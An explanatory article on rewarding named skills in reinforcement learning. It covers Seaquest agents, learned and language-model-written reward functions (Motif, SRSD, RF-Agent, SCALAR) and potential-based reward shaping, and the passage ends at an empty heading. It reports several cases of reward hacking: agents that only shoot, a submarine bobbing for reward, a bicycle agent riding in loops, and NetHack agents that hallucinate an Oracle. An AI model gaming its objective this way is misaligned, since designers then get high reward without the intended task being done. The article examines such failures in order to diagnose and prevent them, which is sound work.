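# Rewarding named skills to make reinforcement learning agents easier to inspect, direct and debug

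## What a skill reward is and what it is meant to achieve

A skill reward is an extra reward that a designer gives a reinforcement learning agent for carrying out one named behaviour, such as bringing a submarine to the surface when its oxygen runs low. The agent receives it alongside the task reward, which is the number the environment gives for success at the whole task. Designers have long added extra rewards to speed up learning. Some researchers now argue for them because they expect a trained agent to be easier to inspect, direct and debug if each part of its reward has a name that people understand.

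### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a game. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state, s, and takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines it by five elements: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function R, and a discount factor γ.

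Training does not aim at the largest reward on the next step, since an agent that chased only that would never take a detour. It aims at the largest return, the discounted sum of all rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is usually slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, set γ to 0.99 for their Atari agents. At that setting, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps, and less than 0.01 if it arrives after 500.

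The policy, π(a | s), is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. A value function is the agent's estimate of the return it will collect. It comes in two forms, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes in one line each:

V(s) = E[G | s]  and  Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

E stands for the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows its policy. V measures how good a situation is, and Q measures how good an action is in that situation. An agent with good Q estimates can take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, a common training method, improves the estimates after every step by moving Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′.

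In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these estimates. For a game with 18 possible actions, it turns each screen into 18 numbers. Each number combines all the rewards the agent may later collect, so a person who reads an estimate of 40 cannot tell whether it stands for two sharks about to be shot or a distant reward for rescuing divers.

### Seaquest, and what a score leaves out

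Sharks and divers come from Seaquest, an Atari game that researchers often use to study this problem. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out. The Farama Foundation's *Seaquest*, the reference page for the benchmark version, lists the 18 actions: doing nothing, firing in place, and moving in any of eight directions with or without firing. The submarine explodes if it touches anything other than a diver.

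Points are the only reward. A shark or enemy submarine is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50. Each time the player surfaces with six divers, an enemy's value rises by 10, up to 90, and a diver's by 50, up to 1,000. Any oxygen left then earns a bonus. A player who surfaces with fewer than six divers loses one of them, and *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) states that a player who surfaces with none loses a life.

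Shooting an enemy earns points at once, while picking up a diver earns nothing until six are aboard and the submarine has surfaced. Zahavy and colleagues blamed this delay for the poor play of the agent they studied. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), an early type of deep agent that learned from screen pixels. Its training also capped large rewards, which reduced the reward for a full load of divers. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. When the researchers sorted 120,000 game states by the network's internal activity, they found that the agent had learned to shoot as many enemies as it could while dodging fire. It never collected more than two divers and sometimes shot at divers instead.

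Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, trained another kind of agent on at least 40 million frames of the game. It averaged 1,749 points over 100 games but had never learned to surface for oxygen. Its score would have climbed from nearly nothing during training, so an engineer who watched only the score would have seen steady progress.

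Comparing scores does not help much either. Among the agents that Emunds and colleagues trained, one using a method called PQN averaged 1,361 points and 4.8 divers collected, while one using PPO, another standard method, averaged 915 points and 6.7 divers. The agent with the higher score was worse at the job the game's manual describes, though this result is only suggestive because the number of divers varied a good deal between the six PQN training runs. The researchers regard agents that only shoot as a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend.

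Even an agent that outscores human experts can fail when its game is simplified. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a C51 agent that averaged about 123,600 points in Seaquest, more than the human expert figure above. When all the enemies were removed, which should make the game easier, the agent scored zero. Agents trained by two other methods also fell to zero, while the study's human players did better without enemies.

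With nothing to shoot, the agent can score only by surfacing with six divers, so a typical score of zero means it typically failed to deliver even one full load. This does not prove that the C51 agent ignored divers in the ordinary game, because a network can also fail when the screen looks unlike anything in its training. But no one could have predicted the zero from its score of 123,600. A score can also hide partial success. In an enemy-free version that Emunds and colleagues used, the PPO agent collected 4.7 divers on average but scored nothing.

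### The basic form

The remedy under discussion is to reward the behaviours themselves. A skill, in this usage, is a behaviour lasting several steps that a person can name and recognise. For n skills the basic form is:

total reward = task reward + w₁ × (skill reward 1) + … + wₙ × (skill reward n)

Each weight w sets how much one skill reward counts in the total. The separate terms, the task reward included, are the reward components. Seaquest divides naturally into three skills, and the formula becomes:

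total reward = game points + w(fight) × fight reward + w(rescue) × rescue reward + w(surface) × surface reward

Emunds and colleagues wrote rewards for exactly these three skills. The fight reward is 1 when the score goes up and -1 when the agent loses a life. The rescue reward follows the game's count of collected divers, and the surface reward is 0.1 for refilling the oxygen tank. Their agent, NEXUS, trains each skill on its own reward and does not add the rewards to the score, but the same definitions also work when they are added.

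As an invented example, suppose w(fight) is 0, since the game already rewards shooting, w(rescue) is 20, w(surface) is 100, and the rescue reward gives 1 per diver. Picking up a diver then immediately earns 0 + 20 × 1 = 20, as much as shooting a shark at the start of the game. Refilling the tank earns 100 × 0.1 = 10. Under the game's own rules, both actions would usually earn nothing at the time, and the agent would have to learn their value from much later rewards or from games it lost.

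The formula alone does not make an agent easier to inspect. Names such as "rescue" and "surface" exist in the designer's code, but if the training method receives only the total reward, the network still learns a single estimate for each action. An estimate of 40 then doesn't show how much each skill contributed. The formula does help the designer understand what training encouraged, but experiments are needed to show whether that understanding also applies to the trained agent.

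### Three claims and how to test them

The first claimed benefit is that a person can inspect the agent and tell what it is pursuing. To test this, a tester could pause the game, show a person the screen and whatever information the agent provides about its skills, and ask what the agent will do next. The person's predictions should be more accurate than those of someone who sees only the screen and the score. Some of the pauses should come in situations that did not occur in training, because a label that fits only familiar situations will mislead people when they most need it. Emunds and colleagues limit their claim to why their agent selects a skill and what the skill's training rewards, and do not include how the network carries the skill out. They measured how short the agent's selection rules are and left a study with human users for later.

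Directing an agent means changing what it does without training it again. Someone might want a more cautious submarine that surfaces earlier, or one that ignores sharks and goes after divers. To test this, an experimenter freezes the network, changes a weight or gives a command, and measures whether the named behaviour shifts as intended while the agent otherwise plays as well as before. An agent trained on the plain sum cannot pass this test, because changing a weight in the formula has no effect until training resumes. To make the agent directable, a designer has to add something, such as a policy that takes the weights as an input, or a two-level agent whose upper part, the selector, chooses which skill to use at each moment.

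Skill rewards are useful for debugging if they help a person find a fault and fix it. Weitkamp and colleagues could see that the agent that never surfaced ran out of oxygen, and they suggested possible causes, including too little exploration and too little information about how the game unfolds over time. They did not establish which was responsible. Had the agent been training with a separate surface reward, an engineer could have looked up how often it received that reward. If it never had, too little exploration would be the first cause to suspect. If it often had and still ran out of oxygen, the reward's weight might be too low, or the rule for giving it might be wrong. In a proper test, people would receive a faulty agent and succeed only if they located the fault, removed it and caused no new one. The test would also need a comparison group that works from the score alone, because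 experienced engineers routinely repair agents without skill rewards.

An agent may pass one of these tests and fail another. A submarine that reliably surfaces on command is easy to direct, even if nobody can predict what it will do when left alone. Results about one benefit are therefore weak evidence for the other two, and papers that use the general term "interpretability" often leave unclear which benefit it refers to.

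### What skill rewards are easily confused with

A person chooses and names a skill reward before training, and the reward then shapes what the agent learns. Several other techniques also give an agent's behaviour a readable label, but they do so differently.

In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent divides its own behaviour into skills and people label them afterwards, so the skills may not match any human concept. Emunds and colleagues note that these skills often overlap, or that the agent ends up using only one of them. People can also label patterns in the behaviour of an agent that has no separate skills. Zahavy and colleagues noticed that their DQN agent, once it had a diver on board, kept shooting until its oxygen became critical and then rose to the surface, a pattern they called a "refuel option". The name fits well enough, though the agent sometimes went up with plenty of oxygen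 left. But the reward had no term for refuelling itself that a designer could have checked or adjusted.

Other methods explain an agent only after training. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls these explanations post-hoc and contrasts them with intrinsic ones, where the policy itself is readable, for example as a set of rules. A common post-hoc method is the heat map, which marks the parts of the screen that most affected an action. Weitkamp and colleagues made heat maps of their Seaquest agent and found no strong response at the oxygen bar, which was a clue to why the agent never surfaced.

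Heat maps can also mislead. Blüml and colleagues describe agents trained on the table-tennis game Pong whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But the agents were working out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which always follows the ball. When the researchers kept that paddle still while the ball flew towards the agent, a PPO agent's score fell from 18 to −15. Skill rewards do not fit neatly on either side of Saulières's distinction, because the objective is readable from the start but the network that carries it out may be as opaque as any other.

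Finally, skill rewards can be confused with auxiliary prediction tasks, which train the network to predict something besides its return, such as the oxygen level 50 steps ahead. These predictions can help the network learn useful features, and engineers can use them as diagnostics. But they carry no reward, so even an accurate prediction that oxygen is about to run out gives the agent no reason to stop shooting sharks.

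### Where the idea comes from

Skill rewards emerged from several areas of research rather than a single founding paper. In research on hierarchical agents, hand-written rewards for parts of a task go back at least to 1999 and 2000. Saulières lists later work that gave the parts human-readable labels or combined them with reward decomposition, which keeps reward components separate. Research on reward design also came to value interpretability, which Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, counts among the properties a designed reward should have. Character animators wanted simulated figures that perform a named movement on request, while some AI safety researchers wanted overseers to be able to see which part of the reward made a plan attractive and change that part quickly.

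## Turning a named skill into a reward function

Anyone who has played Seaquest understands "surface when oxygen is low", but a training method needs a number at every time step. A programmer can write the function that produces this number, or a language model can read the game's manual and write the function as code. Alternatively, people or a language model can compare or label examples of behaviour, and a neural network can learn the function from their answers. These methods differ in how much human work they take and in whether people can read the resulting function, but any of them can reward something other than the skill.

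### Writing the function by hand

Hand-written skill rewards usually work on objects rather than pixels. A program first turns each screen into a list of facts, such as the submarine's depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers aboard. The reward function takes the facts from before and after the agent's action and returns a number. A first draft for the surfacing skill might look like this:

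```
function surface_reward(before, now):
    if before.oxygen < LOW and now.depth < before.depth:
        return 0.1      # oxygen is low and the submarine moved up
    return 0
```

A reward of 0.1 for each upward step encourages the submarine to bob up and down before surfacing. Suppose the surface is 40 steps away and the submarine can survive for 200 steps after its oxygen becomes low. Ascending directly earns 40 × 0.1 = 4. Alternating up and down for the first 160 steps and then ascending earns 80 × 0.1 + 4 = 12, so training would favour bobbing.

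The mistake is easy to make. When Emunds and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o for a climbing reward in the Atari game Kangaroo, its unedited draft gave 0.1 for every step that took the kangaroo higher and subtracted nothing when it came down, so jumping on the spot would pay. A better surfacing reward pays for arriving:

```
function surface_reward(before, now):
    if before.oxygen < LOW and before.depth > 0 and now.depth == 0:
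        return 1        # the submarine has just reached the surface
    return 0
```

The submarine no longer gets a reward for bobbing in deep water, but the programmer still has to settle details that the skill's name doesn't specify. LOW must be high enough for the submarine to reach the surface from the sea floor before its air runs out. Surfacing without a diver loses a life, so the programmer must decide whether it counts as success. The submarine can also collect the reward twice if it can dip under again before its tank has filled past LOW.

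The new version also gives an untrained agent no reward until it happens to reach the surface with little oxygen left. Programmers often solve this problem by adding a small reward for progress. If the function subtracts as much for moving down as it adds for moving up, the agent gains roughly nothing by bobbing up and down.

Writing a reward function by hand takes a programmer's time and a good knowledge of the task. It also requires a reliable way to locate objects, which is easier in an Atari game than in a camera image. But anyone who reads code can then trace each reward to the condition that produced it.

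### Learning the function from comparisons

Some skills are easier to recognise than to define. Few people could write a formula for "explore carefully", but many could look at two examples and pick the more careful one. In comparison-based methods, an annotator makes many such choices, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give each example a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

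P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If two examples have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and at 2 points higher, to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotator's choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean the skill is absent.

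*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to make the comparisons. The game was NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short text message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. *Motif* drew 500,000 pairs of messages from an existing agent's recorded play. For each pair, Meta's Llama 2 model wrote down relevant knowledge of the game, analysed the two messages and chose the better one or neither. A small network then learned to score messages from these choices. *Motif* set low scores to zero and reduced the reward for a message each time that message reappeared in the same game, to keep the agent from repeating one event for reward.

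Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The researchers could also ask for a named style of play by changing the prompt. Compared with a neutral prompt, asking for combat produced 150% more kills, asking for gold produced 106% more gold, and asking to go down the dungeon produced only 17% more descents.

The method needs no hand labelling, but it does need recorded play, a text description of events and several hundred thousand answers from a large language model. The resulting reward function is a network that no one can read line by line. Klissarov and colleagues inspected it by ranking messages by score, and found some faults. The language model tended to choose longer messages. The combat reward had begun to favour attacks on the agent's own pet, because the prompt specified combat without limiting the targets. Under the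 default reward, those attacks ranked among the worst events. Setting low scores to zero also leaves the agent with no penalty for the actions the language model ranked lowest.

The researchers saw a stranger failure when they added the learned reward to a task reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The agents succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a monster called a yellow mold, eat its corpse to hallucinate, and wait near another monster until it looked like the Oracle, which counted as success. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover this trick. When the researchers reworded the prompt but kept nearly the same meaning, the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, a change that would have been very hard to predict by comparing the two prompts.

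That reward covered good play in general. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) built a separate reward for each named skill and found that game messages alone gave the language model too little context to express what each skill required.

### Labelling clips by skill

When there are many skills to teach, it can be more efficient to ask people which skill they see. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, called SRSD. The agent first tries out varied behaviour without a task. From time to time, a labeller watches clips of 25 time steps and marks each one as showing a named skill, such as running, or as irrelevant.

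A network learns from these labels to give every step a score, q, for every label. Adding up the scores over a clip gives a prediction of the clip's label. For an agent that should be performing skill c, the reward at each step is:

skill reward = log [ exp(q(c | s, a)) / Σ exp(q(c′ | s, a)) ]

The sum runs over all labels c′, including "irrelevant". The fraction is the network's estimated probability that this step belongs to skill c, so the reward is close to zero when that probability is high and strongly negative when it is very low. SRSD adds this reward to two others, one for exploring and one for keeping the skills distinct, and gives it more weight as labels come in.

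The case for labelling clips rather than comparing them rests partly on how often each method gives useful information about a skill. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest divide evenly among 16 skills. A labelled clip then has a 50% chance of showing one of the skills. A comparison can teach the network about one chosen skill only if one clip shows that skill and the other doesn't, which happens in about 3% of random pairs according to Hussonnois and colleagues' formula. The formula counts only one order of the two clips, so 6% would be fairer. Either way, the share shrinks as the number of skills grows.

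In a simple navigation task, each skill meant travelling to one sector of a circular room. A comparison-based method began to miss sectors once there were four, while SRSD covered them more evenly in tests with up to 16. On four simulated walking robots, each trained with 1,400 labels, SRSD usually did better than the alternatives, although its lead over the comparison-based method was uncertain until the agents were trained further on specific tasks. Before that further training, SRSD's skills worked better than those of a method that used no human feedback, even with only 40 labels.

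Clips worth labelling were hard to find. When the researchers drew clips at random for a one-legged hopping robot, only 2% of the labels were for named skills. They therefore used the network's predictions to choose clips that probably showed a skill, which raised the share above half for every robot.

However, a program produced nearly all of these labels from task rewards that the researchers already had. The main results therefore show that labels can recover a known reward, which is easier than capturing what people mean by a word. In the one test with human labellers, study authors labelled 400 clips of the navigation task in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, but the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside the target sector, while the program rejected them.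 Each label took about three seconds, but each clip was a single picture of a path, and judging how a robot walks would probably take longer.

A network can also learn the wrong feature from its labels. In Seaquest, every clip of a submarine surfacing for air would show a nearly empty oxygen bar. The network might learn to recognise the bar instead of the ascent, and the agent could then earn the reward by running out of oxygen. Because SRSD collects labels throughout training, a person could see clips of the agent doing this without surfacing and mark them as irrelevant.

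### Having a language model write the code

Language models can also write reward functions as code. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this approach developed for robot control. An early system, Text2Reward, turned task information into Python reward code. Eureka generated a batch of functions, trained an agent with each and used the best one as the starting point for the next batch. RF-Agent keeps all its attempts in a search tree, so the language model can revise or combine earlier ones. It outperformed earlier systems across 17 tasks.

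The output is readable, but each candidate requires a full training run. The search also needs a separate measure of success, such as how often a robot completes its task. For a skill like surfacing when oxygen is low, someone would first have to find a way to measure it, which is most of the original problem.

RF-Agent's language model writes a short design idea before each function. The idea explains the reward to readers only if the code follows it, and Gao and colleagues note that the code can differ from the idea, either because the model makes a mistake or because it later changes the code to fix an error. They added a step to make the two match again. Rewards can also need correction when game manuals are used. Emunds and colleagues started with GPT-4o drafts of skill rewards for Seaquest and Kangaroo, but had to set distance thresholds and rebalance reward terms themselves.

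### SCALAR: revising skills from the agent's attempts

Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further in *SCALAR* by using the agent's experience to correct the language model. They tested it on Craftax, a survival game with Minecraft-style crafting, and on a simpler version, Craftax-Classic. The game's goals require long chains of preparation. To mine a diamond, for example, the agent has to gather wood, build a crafting table, make a series of pickaxes and stay alive throughout.

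The language model, GPT-5, starts with a tutorial and a fixed list of quantities that the game tracks. It lists possible skills and the effect of each one, such as gaining a stone pickaxe. It then adds preconditions, which are the things the agent must have before it starts, and estimates what the skill will use up. Finally, it writes a test for whether the skill is complete and a reward function. In the published example, the reward for making a stone pickaxe is:

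reward = rise in pickaxe level + 0.01 × decrease in distance to the nearest crafting table

The second term guides the agent towards the table. It becomes negative when the agent walks away, so it avoids the fault in the bobbing submarine's reward.

SCALAR discards any skill whose preconditions are out of reach and any skill that adds nothing new. For the diamond goal, it kept 8 of 12 proposed skills. A planner then orders the remaining skills. To learn a new skill, the agent carries out the skills that lead up to it, then practises it until 30% of attempts succeed. To save time, the main version of SCALAR also stores the game state at the point where the preconditions hold and starts most practice attempts from there.

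Once the agent has some successes, the language model examines ten successful attempts and corrects the skill's stated preconditions, effects and estimated resource use. It needs the full record of each attempt. Suppose an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron but the plan supplies only two. The agent may sometimes find a third piece nearby and succeed, and a record of only the start and finish would then suggest that two were enough. If the description changes, SCALAR discards the partly trained policy and restarts training for that skill. If hardly any attempts succeed, the model checks the failures for missing preconditions.

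The table gives success rates in percent after one billion frames of training, averaged over five runs. The first row shows the best result among six standard agents for each goal.

| Agent | Eat a plant (Classic) | Collect a diamond (Classic) | Enter the dungeon | Enter the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard agent | 55.3 | 46.9 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| SCALAR | 91.7 | 88.2 | 58.4 | 9.1 |
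| SCALAR without stored states | 90.7 | 88.2 | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| SCALAR without stored states or revision | 0.0 | 67.3 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of revision, which raised diamond collection from 67.3% to 88.2% and plant eating from zero to 90.7%. In the Gnomish Mines, a deeper level of the dungeon, revision alone accounts for a rise from zero to 1.3%. Zabounidis and colleagues credit it with the full rise to about 9%, but most of that gain came from the stored states.

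For the diamond, revision mainly corrected quantities. The language model had estimated that the agent needed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough, so the agent spent much of its training gathering materials it didn't need. The researchers attribute the overestimates to the model's knowledge of similar games. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to lean "slightly higher for a safe margin" when estimating what a skill would use up.

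The clearest evidence that revision helps comes from a test in which the researchers changed the game's recipes, so they knew exactly what was wrong with the old description. Revision recovered most of the lost performance. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, SCALAR collected diamonds in 5.4% of games without further revision and 86.1% with it. When a crafting table required three pieces of wood instead of two, the rates were 0.7% and 86.7%.

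The comparison with standard agents is harder to interpret. Those agents received rewards for all 22 achievements in the game, including many that don't help to find a diamond, while SCALAR trained only the skills on the path to its goal. Part of its lead therefore comes from this narrower focus. The focus also gave SCALAR's agents no reason to practise fighting zombies and skeletons on the way to the dungeon, so they entered it less often than agents that had learned to fight.

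The language-model calls for all the reported experiments cost $2.83, because SCALAR calls the model only between training runs. Each run took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. But the game has to supply the facts in symbolic form, and the language model must already be able to describe roughly how such games work. Revision fixed wrong amounts and missing preconditions, but it has not been tested whether it could correct a plan built on a mistaken idea of the game.

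Better plans do not show that each reward matches its skill's name. The revision prompts cover preconditions, effects and amounts used, but not reward code. SCALAR also trains earlier skills partly on the rewards of later ones. An agent collecting iron thus learns not to rush towards the ore if that would leave it weak and next to an enemy. This makes the skill more useful, but someone who reads only its reward function will not see all the rewards it was trained on.

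### Checking a skill reward

Reading the code for the stone pickaxe reward isn't enough to tell whether it will reward the right tool. The agent earns the reward for any rise in pickaxe level, so making a wooden pickaxe would count too. This does no harm in SCALAR, where the agent already has a wooden pickaxe when the skill begins, but the same line could reward the wrong tool in an agent without SCALAR's planner. SCALAR checks its generated code for syntax errors and logical consistency, but a function can pass such checks and still depend on an assumption about when the agent will use it.

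A more direct test is to run the function on recorded play and compare its rewards with the judgement of people who did not write it. Researchers can then measure how many of the rewarded moments show the skill, and how many of the moments that show the skill receive a reward. The recordings should include near misses. For surfacing, these might be an ascent with a full tank, a submarine that stops just below the surface, and a lost life after which the game refills the oxygen. If people disagree about such cases, the name needs a clearer definition before anyone can say whether the function matches it.

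Recorded play will not expose every fault, because ordinary players rarely try exploits such as bobbing up and down for 160 steps or eating a yellow mold to hallucinate an Oracle. Testers also need to train an agent on the reward and watch the episodes in which it earns the most. They should keep the other rewards in place, since the NetHack agents learned the yellow mold exploit only when trained on two rewards together. If the reward model is learned, testers should repeat the test after even a small change to the prompt.

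An agent's users may not be able to do this checking themselves. Emunds and colleagues expect users to verify a language model's code, and they argue that people with little programming experience can usually understand simple if-then rules. But SCALAR's prompt forbids "if" statements, because the code has to compile for fast parallel training. Its template for combining the two parts of a reward is `sparse_reward + (sparse_reward == 0.0) * dense_reward`. A programmer can work out that the guiding reward counts only when the main reward is zero, but many players could not. Yet a player is more likely than a programmer to notice that a surfacing reward ignores the life lost by coming up without a diver. A plain-language description of the reward would let the player help with the checking, provided a programmer has confirmed that it still matches the code.

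## Adding skill rewards to the task reward

The simplest way to use skill rewards is to add them to the task reward and train one policy on the total. The training method needs no changes, since it still receives a single number at each step. The designer only has to choose a weight for each skill reward. But if a weight is too large, the behaviour that earns the most reward no longer completes the task.

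### When a bonus outweighs the task

Take an invented task with a discount factor of 0.99. Finishing it takes 20 steps, pays 20 and ends the episode. At the start, that reward is worth

20 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 16.4

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for a skill that the agent can carry out on every second step, beginning at once. An agent that repeats the skill forever and never finishes collects

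0.5 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.1

The best policy is therefore never to finish, although the task reward is 40 times as large as one bonus. Repeating the skill for a while and then finishing is no better. Each repetition delays the finish by two steps, which lowers the value of finishing from 16.4 to 16.0 (about 0.33 before rounding). The bonus of 0.5 is larger than that loss, so one more repetition is always worthwhile. With a bonus below 0.33, the best policy is to finish straight away.

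The break-even point also depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, a delay of two steps reduces the discounted task reward by only about 0.04, and any larger bonus keeps the agent from finishing. An engineer who raises the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore make a harmless skill reward harmful without changing its weight.

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They had added a reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop to collect it repeatedly.

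Looking at the weights is not a reliable way to spot the danger. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a weight of 1,000 for scoring a goal and 0.05 for speed towards the ball, a ratio of 20,000. The robot receives the scoring reward once per goal but can earn the speed reward at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant speed of 1 towards the ball would be worth 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 in the long run, so a goal would be worth only about 200 times as much. Such comparisons become harder with more terms, and *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names more than ten weighted terms, from keeping the head upright to a constant reward for continuing to ride.

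Sometimes no setting of the weights gives the intended behaviour. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), the researchers wanted a legged robot to roll towards a target. The robot hopped like a frog when the reward for heading towards the target dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for spinning dominated. It rolled properly only after the researchers locked some of its joints at 90 degrees. Adding rewards together can also let one skill crowd out the rest, as Emunds and colleagues found when they trained Seaquest agents on combined skill rewards.

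### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of bonus that cannot displace the task. The designer first writes a potential, Φ, which gives every state a number. States that look closer to success get higher numbers. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a clearly higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. In the invented task, suppose the state just after the skill has a potential of 0.5 and all others have zero. Carrying out the skill adds 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 to the reward. Leaving that state on the next step subtracts 0.5, which is worth 0.495 after one step of discounting, so the two changes cancel exactly.

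Without the γ, each round trip would give the agent a net reward of 0.005. The guiding term in SCALAR's pickaxe reward gives the agent a reward each time it reduces its distance to the crafting table. This term has almost the same form but leaves out the γ.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

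The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the last term is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent has no control over its starting state. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as a "credit" that the agent loses from its later total. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, the argument holds however the environment behaves, so a designer can rely on it without understanding the game's dynamics.

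The last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), approaches zero in a task that never ends, as long as the potential stays within fixed limits. If the task does end, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every final state. Otherwise, if Φ grows with the number of divers aboard a Seaquest submarine, a submarine that explodes on its last life would keep the bonus for the divers it was carrying. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also applies when an experimenter cuts an episode short after a fixed number of steps.

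*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also states the theorem's converse, which is that no other form of bonus that depends only on a single step is safe in every environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to know something about that game to be sure.

### The designer's dilemma

The guarantee also limits what such a bonus can do. Suppose a designer wants a cautious submarine that surfaces with a third of its oxygen left, but submarines in Seaquest score highest by staying down until the last safe moment. No potential can make the cautious policy optimal, because shaping doesn't change how policies rank. If surfacing early and surfacing late earned the same score, they would still be equally good after shaping. The bonus can only help the agent more quickly discover skills that the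 task already rewards, such as collecting divers.

An ordinary bonus can make early surfacing optimal by changing which policy is best. The designer then has to make sure that the new best policy still does the rest of the task. Anyone who uses skill rewards to give an agent a particular style of behaviour has to accept some risk that it won't do the rest of the task.

The risk is smaller if the agent can earn the bonus only once. In the invented task, an agent that receives 0.5 only for the first use of the skill will carry it out once, finish two steps late and lose 0.33 of the task's value. More generally, an agent that follows the best policy never gives up more of the task's return than the total bonus it can earn, so a single bonus of 0.5 limits the loss to 0.5. The agent must be able to observe whether it has already received the bonus, since otherwise the same state would sometimes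 give the bonus and sometimes not. A one-off bonus suits a skill like fetching a tool better than one like surfacing, which the submarine needs throughout the game.

Many engineers take the risk and check the result. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses without the guarantee.

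Other researchers have tried to let designers add any bonus without changing the task's optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that gradually shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training. The paper's own method, as Bahrpeyma explains, uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus at each step so that the task's best actions still rank highest. Neither method gives an optimal agent a reason to keep a skill that the task does not need, because both aim to preserve the task's optimal policies. The correction also makes the reward harder to read, because it no longer comes from the designer's function alone.

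### Training that stops short of the best policy

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and training usually stops before reaching one. A potential can therefore affect which policy the agent learns, even though it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

Wiewiora helps explain this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proving that an agent that receives the bonus learns in the same way as one that receives no bonus but starts with every estimate Q(s, a) raised by Φ(s). The potential works like a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. The equivalence holds for agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks.

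Even a perfect potential can fail to help an agent learn. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each square as its potential. The best action in each square then earned a total reward of zero, and every worse action earned less. Yet agents whose Q estimates all started at 1 or at −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Agents whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, but their performance took much longer to stabilize.

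The starting values mattered because the agent compares actions it has tried with actions it has not. If all estimates start at 1, every untried action looks better than the correct one, so the agent has to try them all. If they start at −1 and γ is 0.99, a wrong action with a penalty smaller than 0.01 looks better than the untried actions, and the agent tends to repeat it. Müller and Kudenko showed that adding a suitable constant to the potential in all non-final states can correct this. In theory the constant does not change the best policy, but in their experiments it changed how fast agents learned.

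They also discuss a problem for anyone who debugs an agent by reading its rewards. When the potential is positive, a small step in the right direction can earn a negative bonus. If the potential rises from 10 to 10.1 and γ is 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 × 10.1 − 10 = −0.001. An engineer reading the log of a slowly rising submarine could find a penalty at every step and conclude that the surfacing reward had the wrong sign. To interpret the bonuses correctly, the engineer has to add them up over the whole path.

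### Explicable reward design

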